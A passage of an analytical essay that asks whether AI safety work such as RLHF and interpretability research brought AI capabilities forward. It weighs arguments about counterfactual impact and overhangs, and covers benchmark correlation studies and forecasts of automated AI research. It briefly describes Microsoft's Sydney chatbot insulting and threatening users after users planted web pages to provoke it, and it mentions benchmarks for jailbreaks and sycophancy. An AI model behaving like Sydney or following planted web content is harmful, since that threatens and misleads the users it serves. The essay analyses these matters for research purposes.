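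A researcher deciding only for herself should use the smaller figure. But if others are likely to reason as she does, or would follow her example, her decision is partly a decision for the group. Ngo recommends assuming this by default. The length of the group's lead in 2022 is unclear because Google already had LaMDA, a chatbot it had trained without RLHF and hadn't released widely.

Researchers also have to apply the same estimate to a contribution's benefits and its harms. Habryka recalled that before ChatGPT, people who defended RLHF work told him it probably wouldn't happen without them. If so, they were responsible for its commercial effects as well as its benefits to safety. Another reader made the same point in reverse: if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have been roughly neutral. Christiano answered that doing things sooner is the main effect anything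 has in science and engineering, and that it also matters how people do them. That's a fair answer, but if safety researchers got RLHF two years early to study, companies also got it two years early to sell, unless it had no commercial use until later.

People who want to do a piece of work have an obvious motive for believing that it will happen anyway. Conjecture, an AI safety company, says in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that such arguments should meet a higher standard, because the incentives to advance capabilities are strong and the few people working on alignment have little time to look for counter-arguments. One way to apply a higher standard is to ask for the name of someone who would otherwise have done the work. Other people can examine the claim that "Schulman would have done it by 2022", as Habryka did, whereas "somebody would have done it" is almost impossible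 to refute.

### Whether supervised training would have been enough

Without RLHF, OpenAI might still have built a similar product another way. The main alternative was supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good conversations. OpenAI had released one model trained each way, and the comparisons he had seen showed real but modest differences. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could use it easily, and because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

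Habryka thought RLHF gave developers much finer control, especially over what a model must not say, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. One reader suggested a way to reconcile the two views. RLHF might improve good answers only a little but prevent many bad ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

Microsoft then released a chatbot in its search engine Bing, in February 2023. It called itself Sydney and was soon insulting and threatening its users. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that supervised training produces a product nobody could sell. Christiano concluded that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself a lot, which even older models without RLHF didn't do. Sydney could also search the web, and some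 users planted pages there to provoke it. For these reasons, Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF in general.

Ngo sides with Habryka and adds a result from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion. If RLHF can make up for a hundredfold difference in size, it's hard to call it a minor improvement. But OpenAI's announcement described the larger model simply as GPT-3. Ngo takes this to mean a GPT-3 with supervised training. If it was the plain version, the comparison doesn't show whether supervised training would have done as well as RLHF. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also thought the small model had probably learned the tastes of those particular raters.

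Schulman's account is the most useful, since he knew what his team had tried. He told Patel that one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, because it's hard to train a model to match them exactly. He said several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers each time, could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT, though this would have taken real work and been a bit more like reinforcement learning. He also thought another OpenAI model, released shortly before, would have come fairly close with a chat window added, but that model used reinforcement learning too.

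Christiano was probably right that a substitute existed, and Habryka was probably right that it was harder to get working. The date shift depends on how much longer OpenAI would have needed to get the harder method working. A few months seems more likely than a few years, because the underlying model already existed.

### Fundamentals and accidents

Christiano thought he and Habryka disagreed about history in general. He tends to credit fundamentals, such as better chips and models, while Habryka gives more weight to particular events and decisions. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had far underestimated what language models could do. He thought they were bound to realize this, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4.

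GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right, ChatGPT made the world notice AI at most 15 weeks earlier. It moved AGI by less than that, because AI progress would have continued during those weeks anyway. Suppose the added attention sped up progress by 25%. Over 15 weeks, that adds just under four weeks of progress, which is the top of Christiano's range. He suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT moved forward in time, and how far, rather than how much investment it caused.

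Habryka worried more about lasting changes. ChatGPT brought Google and Microsoft fully into the race, and he thought both were less careful than the companies already leading it. He also feared that regulation would be much harder to pass with such powerful firms involved. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect in March, these changes also came only 15 weeks early. But if the race depended on the surprise of one hugely popular product, the changes might otherwise have come much later or been milder.

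The investment in AI since then doesn't settle this. Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI, and notes that AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. But Christiano's view also predicts spending on that scale, because investors had good reasons to pay for systems that kept getting more useful, and would presumably have discovered those reasons within a year or so without ChatGPT.

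Christiano also had a more general objection to attributing $10 billion to ChatGPT. He listed other things that had influenced AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, the surprising effectiveness of the transformer, Google's early reluctance to build bigger language models, Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI, and the release of GPT-3. He argued that if each of them gets as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects will add up to far more than investment could have varied.

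He later noticed a mistake in this and pointed it out in Habryka's defence. Suppose investment in a given year typically comes out $100 billion above or below expectations. The variance is the square of this typical deviation, so in billions it's 100 × 100 = 10,000. When causes are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. A cause that typically moves investment up or down by $10 billion has a variance of 10 × 10 = 100, so a hundred such causes could make up the total. Their effects sum to $1,000 billion if one ignores direction, but some raise investment and others lower it, so they mostly cancel.

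The correction makes Habryka's figure easier to defend. He had estimated that successful and unsuccessful products account for $50–125 billion of the variation in AI investment, so $10 billion was 8–20% of that variation. If the $50–125 billion is a typical deviation, $10 billion is only 0.6–4% of the variance. It would then take between 25 and about 150 independent causes of the same size to account for all the variance, and the fastest-growing app in history was surely among the top 25 events in AI that year.

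But most of the causes on Christiano's list aren't independent. ChatGPT needed GPT-3.5, the model underneath it, and GPT-3.5 needed the transformer and good chips. If an effect worth $10 billion requires the work of four people, each can truthfully say that the whole $10 billion depended on their work. It would be a mistake to add their claims together to get $40 billion, or to reject one claim because the other three are also true. The way to challenge such a claim is to show that a replacement for that person's work was close.

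Christiano had a simpler reason to expect safety research to have small effects. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it, and each addition matters less when many people work on AI at once. He thought this should be a starting assumption that the details of a particular case could overturn. Ngo gave details that point the other way. Dario Amodei, who justified building larger models partly as a way to improve safety research, led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Irving persuaded DeepMind to take language models seriously. But people with no connection to alignment invented the transformer and first used it to train a general language model. Christiano thought the strongest case against safety researchers was their part in training language models, and that RLHF mattered less.

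### What an overhang gives back

Some of the delay from holding back a technique may disappear later if an overhang builds up, meaning unused potential that developers can then use quickly. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have created one. The underlying models would have kept improving while people underestimated them, and investment would have risen more abruptly once somebody showed what they could do. He expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

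For example, if holding back RLHF had left the field eight weeks behind by 2023, and faster progress afterwards had made up three-quarters of that delay, AGI would have arrived only two weeks later. If the eight-week estimate already allowed for the catch-up, subtracting it again would count it twice.

How much of a delay can be made up later depends on what was missing. If good models are unused only because a training method is missing, the first company to find the method can catch up in months. A year's delay in funding is harder to make up, because data centres take a long time to build. Some research also has to be done in sequence, because each experiment depends on the result of the last, and extra staff can't make up that lost time. The overhang argument is therefore fairly convincing for RLHF as a technique, but less so for the investment that followed ChatGPT.

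Ngo objects to how people used the argument. Normally, work done earlier lets others build on it earlier. An overhang can reverse this only if something else limits progress later on. He thinks safety-minded people kept assuming such a limit while finding reasons to improve algorithms, increase investment and raise public awareness, one after another. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", since the assumed limit was always whatever nobody had yet decided to work on.

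The last candidate for that limit was the supply of chips. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued that faster progress on algorithms would help prevent an overhang of computing power. Ngo believed him until he heard about Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power that Altman had seemed worried about. Some safety researchers now also take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone, on the chips that already exist. If they are right, a shortage of chips wouldn't have slowed the final stretch, and work that people justified by the overhang simply brought AGI closer. (Ngo doesn't expect this to happen himself.)

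Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, defended the early RLHF work in reply to Ngo but conceded that the overhang arguments now look bad or half-baked. Another reader, who once found those arguments very convincing, had come to doubt that the language model boom would have gone much faster if it had started four years later. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a four-year wait cuts the price of computing to a quarter, but developers have increased their computing power far more than fourfold by spending more.

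One reader thought Ngo had attacked the wrong version of the argument. As this reader understood it, accelerating AI now brings every level of capability forward, but progress at each level is then slower than it would otherwise have been because less computing power is available. For example, if the last stretch before AGI takes twelve months when companies start early and ten when they start late, AGI can still arrive earlier in the first case. In this version, the world gets more time with nearly dangerous systems, though the slower progress need not cancel out the acceleration. That extra time matters only to someone who thinks those months are especially valuable for safety work.

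### Chollet's estimate in the other direction

Christiano and Habryka both assumed that ChatGPT brought AGI closer. But François Chollet, then at Google, told Patel in the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet* that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by "probably like 5-10 years".

Chollet gave two reasons. First, leading laboratories had published nearly all their best results until OpenAI stopped and the others followed. Mike Knoop, later his partner at Ndea, added that open publication had produced the transformer. Second, language models were absorbing nearly all the new money and talent, and Chollet regarded them as an "off-ramp" from the path to AGI. He thought the field had made faster progress around 2015, with a thousandth as many people, because they explored more directions.

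This estimate is about 16 to 33 times as large as the 16 weeks at the top of Habryka's range for ChatGPT, and it has the opposite sign, because Chollet gave a different answer to the earlier question of whether language models are on the route to AGI. Hype about them speeds up progress toward AGI if they are, and otherwise draws people away from whatever is on that route.

Someone unsure whether language models are on the route to AGI could average the two estimates. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that they are, in which case OpenAI brought AGI forward by 12 weeks, and a 10% chance that they aren't, in which case it delayed AGI by seven and a half years (390 weeks). Her expected shift is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 390, a delay of about 28 weeks. She would have to be 97% sure of language models for the expected shift to be zero. Because the possible delay is so much larger than the possible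 speedup, its size matters more than the exact probability, so it needs a better justification than Chollet gave in conversation.

Chollet's estimate that OpenAI delayed AGI by 5 to 10 years now looks far too large. In the same interview, he doubted that a language model would score 80% on his ARC puzzles within a year, and o3 passed that mark six months later. He has since forecast AGI in about five years. If OpenAI had caused that much delay, then without it AGI would have arrived by now, perhaps several years ago, and it's hard to see which of the neglected approaches of 2016 would have produced it.

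Secrecy has probably slowed some research, but only by months where anyone can measure the delay. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable one the following January. The loss of attention to other approaches is harder to judge, since nobody knows what researchers would have found if more of them had pursued those approaches. But the boom also paid for chips and AI coding tools that can help explore them, including Chollet's approach.

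## Checking the estimates against past research

Christiano and Habryka argued about human feedback, a piece of safety research that had clearly helped to build a product. To judge whether that was unusual, it would help to know how often safety research has made AI systems more capable, and how much difference an ordinary advance makes. Nobody has a full count of such cases, and the best evidence is one well-documented case from interpretability and a statistical test of safety benchmarks. Several studies have also tried to estimate how much different ideas contributed to progress in language models.

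### Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos

A transformer contains many attention heads, small components that each carry information from earlier in a text to the current position. Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads that work together to continue patterns. The first head labels each word with the word before it. If "The cat" appears some lines after "The cat sat on the mat", the second head, called the induction head, finds the word labelled "cat", which is "sat", and makes "sat" more likely to come next.

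Anthropic's researchers argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its input without further training. Later work supports this on at least one task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads in three small models that were learning to predict invented sequences. Two of the models then did no better than guessing, and the largest got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

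Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every word with every earlier word, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but they used to be worse at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues drew on Anthropic's account in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) and tested small models on two artificial tasks. In one, a model had to recall the symbol that had followed a special marker. In the other, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then had to answer "2" when it saw "a" again.

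The existing state space models did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a new one, called H3, specifically to do both tasks. They also trained larger versions of each design on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better:

| Design | Recall after a marker | Recall from pairs | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – |
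| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (state space model) | 6.8% | 78% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

The insight from interpretability mattered much less in hybrid models, so the path from safety research to a more capable model is less direct than it looks. Fu and colleagues also tried hybrids in which two of the twelve layers used ordinary attention. The H3 hybrid scored 19.6, and a hybrid of Gated State Spaces, the older design that had failed both tasks, scored 19.8. Both beat the transformer. Two layers of attention supplied nearly everything the older design had lacked.

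*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 a few months later and again used tasks from interpretability to guide the design. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer while using 20% less training computation.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two papers, concluded that they probably wouldn't shorten timelines much, because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. The post's author still became more worried about publishing interpretability research, since the papers showed that understanding models better can lead to better models. One reader didn't think the case should change anyone's mind much, because researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, and as far as he knew none of those advances had lasted as models grew.

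### What became of the designs

The forecast about the architecture now looks too confident. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) combined H3's design with a standard part of the transformer, and made what the model keeps in its running summary depend on the input. Two artificial tasks, including the induction-heads task, motivated the second change. Mamba's 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

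One of Mamba's successors is Gated DeltaNet, whose paper is subtitled "Improving Mamba2 with Delta Rule". Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, extended Gated DeltaNet into Kimi Delta Attention. They reported that a hybrid built from it was the first such design to beat full attention in fair comparisons. The Chinese company Moonshot then scaled the design up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers among K3's 93. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 and is one of the strongest models that anyone can download.

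So within four years, descendants of H3 made up most of the layers in a leading open model. Outsiders don't know whether the best closed models use anything similar. It's harder to say how much of this depended on induction heads. H3 also borrowed from linear attention, a 2020 approximation of attention that takes less compute, and Kimi Delta Attention is a form of linear attention. Researchers also had tests of memory before anyone described induction heads. The copying task that Gu and Dao adapted dates from 2016. Without the work on induction heads, somebody would probably still have noticed that state space models were bad at recall, though perhaps some months later.

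The field mainly gained faster processing of long texts. *Kimi Linear* generates text six times as fast as full attention when the text is a million tokens (words or pieces of words) long. This speedup is valuable, especially for AI agents that work on one task for hours, but it is one of many improvements in K3, and interpretability deserves only part of the credit for it. The case shows that interpretability can contribute to capable models, but gives little reason to think the contribution brought transformative AI closer by more than days.

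### Recording both scores

Dan Hendrycks, co-author of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had challenged readers of Soares's request to name a substantial advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. He thought the record showed almost no capabilities externalities from such research. As in that paper, he wanted researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and capabilities instead of arguing about them. For example, they could record how reliably the method detects a hidden backdoor in a model, along with the model's accuracy across many ordinary tasks. If only the safety score improves, the method has no measurable externality.

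This is a good test of a method's direct effect on the model being studied. It would have missed the effect of describing induction heads, because the description itself changed no model's score. The effect came months later, through a design by other people. A researcher who reports both scores has ruled out the most obvious kind of externality, but still has to consider what others might do with the idea.

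Hendrycks and his colleagues later ran a related test in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), to see whether models score better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests of progress in safety, simply because they are more capable. They took 26 chat models and combined each model's results on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test results that varies most from model to model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. The correlations can range from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for reversed ones.

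| Safety benchmark (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY: questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS: knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench: giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval: treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
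| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy: not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP: lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability.

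The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of topic. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated. Ren and colleagues found such results hard to predict from intuitive arguments, which supports Hendrycks's preference for measuring.

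However, these correlations show only that more capable models get better scores on TruthfulQA. Finding out whether work on truthfulness makes models more capable would require comparing the same model with and without a researcher's method, so the correlations can't establish how often safety research advances capabilities. They do give reason to worry about incentives, because a team rewarded for raising its MT-Bench score can succeed by building a smarter model and call the result safety. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability and backdoors for lack of established benchmarks, so their study can't confirm Hendrycks's view of interpretability. They tested models from 2024 or earlier and recommended repeating such checks as training methods change.

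### Which ideas made models more efficient

If a piece of safety research does improve capabilities, its effect on when transformative AI arrives depends on the size of the improvement. Researchers usually measure the improvement by how much computing power it saves. A 2× gain lets developers reach the same performance with half the computation.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated such gains from historical data. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, amount of training data and publication date. The effect of the date captures everything that made newer models better than older ones of the same size, including better data. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval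 of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that comes to a gain of about 22,000×.

They then added a term for whether a model was a transformer, and estimated that the transformer gave a gain of 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. Since gains multiply, the transformer's share of the total gain is log 7.2 / log 22,000, or about 20%, which is equivalent to nearly two years of the field's progress in algorithms. The method is not precise enough to measure the effect of any smaller idea.

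In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than 1.5×. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from switching to the transformer, gives a predicted improvement of 21.7×, but the complete modern model was only 7.9× as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer.

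That is nowhere near 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained both designs at several sizes, because the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. They extended the trend to the scale of 2023 and added estimates for some things they hadn't tested:

| Step | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total (by logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352× | 72% |
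| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other steps in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The transformer's share is 20% in one study and 72% in the other, mainly because Ho and colleagues' formula makes the transformer's gain almost the same at every scale. Both figures are uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that Gundlach and colleagues used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations to train each LSTM and extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. He also criticizes his own study for assuming that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. A critic calculated that correcting this assumption could make the estimated progress up to nine times slower.

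Much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of the public model designs and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data brought a gain of 12×, and six years of improvements to the models brought 3.7×. They warned against concluding that work on models hardly mattered, because its main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible. A change that stops a huge run from breaking down can be essential even if it saves no computation in a small experiment.

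### A typical paper and a rare one

These rates allow a rough conversion from efficiency into time. Ho and colleagues' figures have algorithms doubling the value of each unit of computation every eight months, while developers doubled the computation itself every six. Together, that's a doubling of "effective compute" about every 3.4 months. If AI progress depends only on effective compute, an idea with a gain of *g* saves log₂(*g*) × 3.4 months:

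| Gain | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 1% (a small adjustment) | a day and a half |
| 1.5× (a very good component) | 2 months |
| 7.2× (the transformer, according to Ho and colleagues) | 10 months |
| 352× (the transformer, according to Gundlach and colleagues) | 29 months |

These times apply only if nobody else would ever have had the idea. If a rival would have found the 1.5× component three weeks later, finding it first saves at most three weeks. On this scale, Christiano's estimate of a few days for four years of work corresponds to a lasting gain of about 3% that no one else would have found, which seems reasonable for a productive researcher.

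A typical paper does far less than the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, because developers still use those components and never adopt most proposed improvements. Suppose that of 1,000 papers, 980 change nothing, 19 each bring a gain of 5% (worth about a week), and one is an advance as large as the transformer, worth 10 months. The median paper then saves nothing, and the average paper saves a little under half a day. About two-thirds of that average comes from the one large advance, so estimating a paper's expected date shift mostly means estimating the chance that it is such an advance.

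Small experiments may not reveal which paper that is. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that an idea whose benefit grows with scale, as the transformer's seems to, can look modest or even useless in a small test. Other tricks help small models but not large ones. A safety researcher who measures a 2% capability gain on a small model therefore learns rather little about the effect on the next generation.

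### How much a harmless record proves

Suppose an interpretability researcher has published five papers, none of which advanced capabilities, and is wondering whether a sixth would. Before the first paper, she thought it equally likely that one paper in 20 has a large effect and that one in 200 does. The chance of five harmless papers in a row is 77% at the first rate and 98% at the second, so her credence in the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If a large effect means bringing transformative AI 100 days closer, the expected effect of her sixth paper drops from 2.75 days to about 2.5.

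A hundred harmless papers would be much better evidence and would reduce that credence to about 1%. Interpretability has produced far more papers than that, so the whole field's record is more reassuring than any one researcher's. But the calculation assumes that every paper has the same chance of being harmful, which is wrong if interpretability is getting better.

Many researchers think interpretability has done little for capabilities because it has had little effect overall. In the discussion of the case study, one critic noted that it had led to about as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capabilities. If people come to understand models well enough to find deception inside them, they may also understand them well enough to see which parts waste computation. The lack of harm so far dates from a period when people could do neither, so it is good evidence about next month's paper,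 which will probably use similar tools, but poor evidence about the breakthrough researchers hope for.

Someone who defends interpretability research as the key to safe AI can't also use its past weakness to argue that it is harmless. A reader of the case study made the converse point that anyone who doubts interpretability will ever do much for safety should be similarly doubtful that it will do much to speed up AI.

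## Estimating the effect of automating AI research

An interpretability paper can speed up AI progress only if somebody uses its idea to build something. AI systems that do AI research speed up progress directly, and the better systems that result can speed it up again. Forecasters have modelled this kind of acceleration in more detail than any other, and in 2026 they could begin comparing their models with measurements.

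### From faster engineers to faster progress

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, expected that around the end of 2026 AI systems would be able to do about half of the self-contained engineering tasks that take a person at an AI company eight hours. He guessed that these systems would make engineers about twice as fast, and that a speed-up of more than four times would be hard to reach.

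Most of that gain would not translate into faster progress toward better models, because engineers are only part of a research staff and the staff also need computing power for their experiments. Greenblatt represented this with two exponents, both below 1 to reflect diminishing returns. He treated engineers who work X times as fast as equivalent to a whole staff working X^0.7 times as fast, and assumed that a staff working Y times as fast makes research go Y^0.6 times as fast.

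AI also improves because companies train models on more computers, and faster research doesn't speed up that part of progress. Greenblatt thought research accounted for about 55% of progress, and at most 65%. At 55%, if doubling the engineers' speed makes research 1.34 times as fast, overall progress becomes 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 1.34 = 1.19 times as fast.

| Engineers' speed | Research speed | Overall progress if research drives 55% | Overall progress if research drives 65% |
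|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.34× | 1.19× | 1.22× |
| 4× | 1.79× | 1.43× | 1.51× |

He reported 1.2× and 1.5×, and called both charitable. The exponents are guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. If experiments needed so little computing power that the second exponent was 1, engineers working four times as fast would roughly double overall progress.

Greenblatt also tried a second method, which was to draw a curve between the present and a later milestone. He assumed that AI was already speeding up overall progress by 1.05×, and that it would do so by 3.6× once there was a superhuman coder, a system better, faster and cheaper than the best human programmers. He put that milestone five years away at the current rate. If Y is the number of years of progress made at that rate,

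**speed-up = 1 + 0.05 × (2.6/0.05)^(Y/5)**

The extra speed starts at 0.05 and grows 52-fold over the five years, to 2.6. After 1.3 years it is 0.05 × 52^0.26, or 0.14, so progress runs at 1.14×, rising to 1.24× after two years. These figures are close to those from the first method, but Greenblatt noted that the two methods share some reasoning.

Faster progress makes each point on the curve arrive sooner. When Greenblatt allowed for this, his estimate for the superhuman coder fell from five years to about three and a half, although progress didn't double in speed until the third year. In this model, all the help that AI gives to AI research brings the date forward by about a year and a half. If one person's work made the extra speed 1% larger throughout, the superhuman coder would arrive about three days sooner, provided nobody else would have made the same improvement.

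Greenblatt gave a 15% chance that AIs limited to eight-hour tasks would more than double the pace of overall progress. About seven percentage points of that came from possibilities outside his calculation, such as AIs producing much better training data for their successors.

### The multipliers in AI 2027

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated what would happen after the superhuman coder was built. The forecast was part of the AI 2027 scenario, so they assumed that the coder existed in March 2027 and that companies added no computing power for training after that. They used a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of 5, a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in five weeks without any AI built after 2024.

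| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Median time to the next milestone with only human researchers | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap at all) | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
| Superintelligence at every mental task | 2,000 | – | – |

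The medians hide enormous uncertainty. For the 95 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2.4 years to a million.

They built the first multiplier from guesses about how a company would use abundant, cheap programming. Putting all its computers on the most urgent project might make research 1.5 to 3 times faster, and running smaller experiments might make it 1.2 to 2 times faster. They also included factors for catching bugs early and for running more elaborate experiments, and one that lowered the estimate because copies of one AI share blind spots. The product was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

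The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They made two other estimates based on surveys, 26 and 24, and chose 25. They found the agreement surprising, but both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for raising every researcher to the level of the best. That factor came from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The estimate of 26 also used a poll of six safety researchers, who typically thought they'd work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% for researchers at leading companies. With 60%, the multiplier would have been around 50.

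In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. They thought this was unavoidable, because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Tom Davidson, who has modelled how AI might speed up its own development, summarises the feedback in one number, *r*. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, the value of the AI systems' research labour doubles *r* times. If AI does all the research and chips never limit it, each doubling of effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was an *r* of 2, which means each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together take one more year, though physical limits would end this acceleration at some point. With an *r* of 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the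 last, so progress gradually slows.

In two worked examples, Kokotajlo and Lifland got values for *r* of about 4 and 2.3. They thought their estimates tended to be higher than Davidson's because they gave more weight to improvements in the quality of AI researchers, as opposed to their number.

The main objection is that the best data on *r* comes from narrow problems with a clear score, such as making a chess program stronger. Inventing new ways to train models may become harder much faster than tuning a chess program does, so data from narrow problems could put the estimate of *r* on the wrong side of 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland mostly avoided this problem by asking how long people would need to get from an automated average researcher to an automated top one. That question is more relevant, but they had to guess the answer.

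The parts of research that AI can't speed up limit how much faster research can go overall, a rule known in computer science as Amdahl's law. If researchers spend 20% of their time waiting for training runs, making everything else instantaneous speeds up research by only five times. A 25-fold speed-up would require waiting to take up at most 4% of their time. One of Greenblatt's readers thought people rely on this law too much, because extra resources also let researchers take on problems that weren't practical before. That objection is fair for moderate speed-ups, but a company still has to train a model to benefit from a better training method. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since added this training time to its forecasting model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

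### How the forecasts changed in 2026

In early 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15% months earlier. By full automation, he meant that firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he explained that several new models in a row had beaten his expectations. He also expected a large increase in training computation that year.

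Greenblatt's biggest error concerned software tasks that need no new ideas and whose results are easy to check. He had expected AIs to manage such tasks about four times as long as those in METR's standard tests, but the ratio turned out to be around 20. An AI can write its own tests for such a task and keep fixing mistakes until the program passes. In Greenblatt's own trials, AI agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two software projects. On a hard AI research task, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. This difference supports his original argument that engineering can speed up far more than research does.

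The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the change came from faster measured progress. Kokotajlo also lowered the score on METR's tests that he thought an Automated Coder would need, because one new model had impressed him.

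In mid-2026 the group adopted a simpler method. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. However, he thought the current speed-up could be as low as 1.04×, which would make the date almost two years later.

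The AI Futures Project also tried extrapolating from companies' revenue and from the length of tasks that AIs can do, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence, since he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. The group conceded that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. It found that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027.

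### An outside measurement

The best evidence about actual acceleration comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times that rate wouldn't be surprising (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

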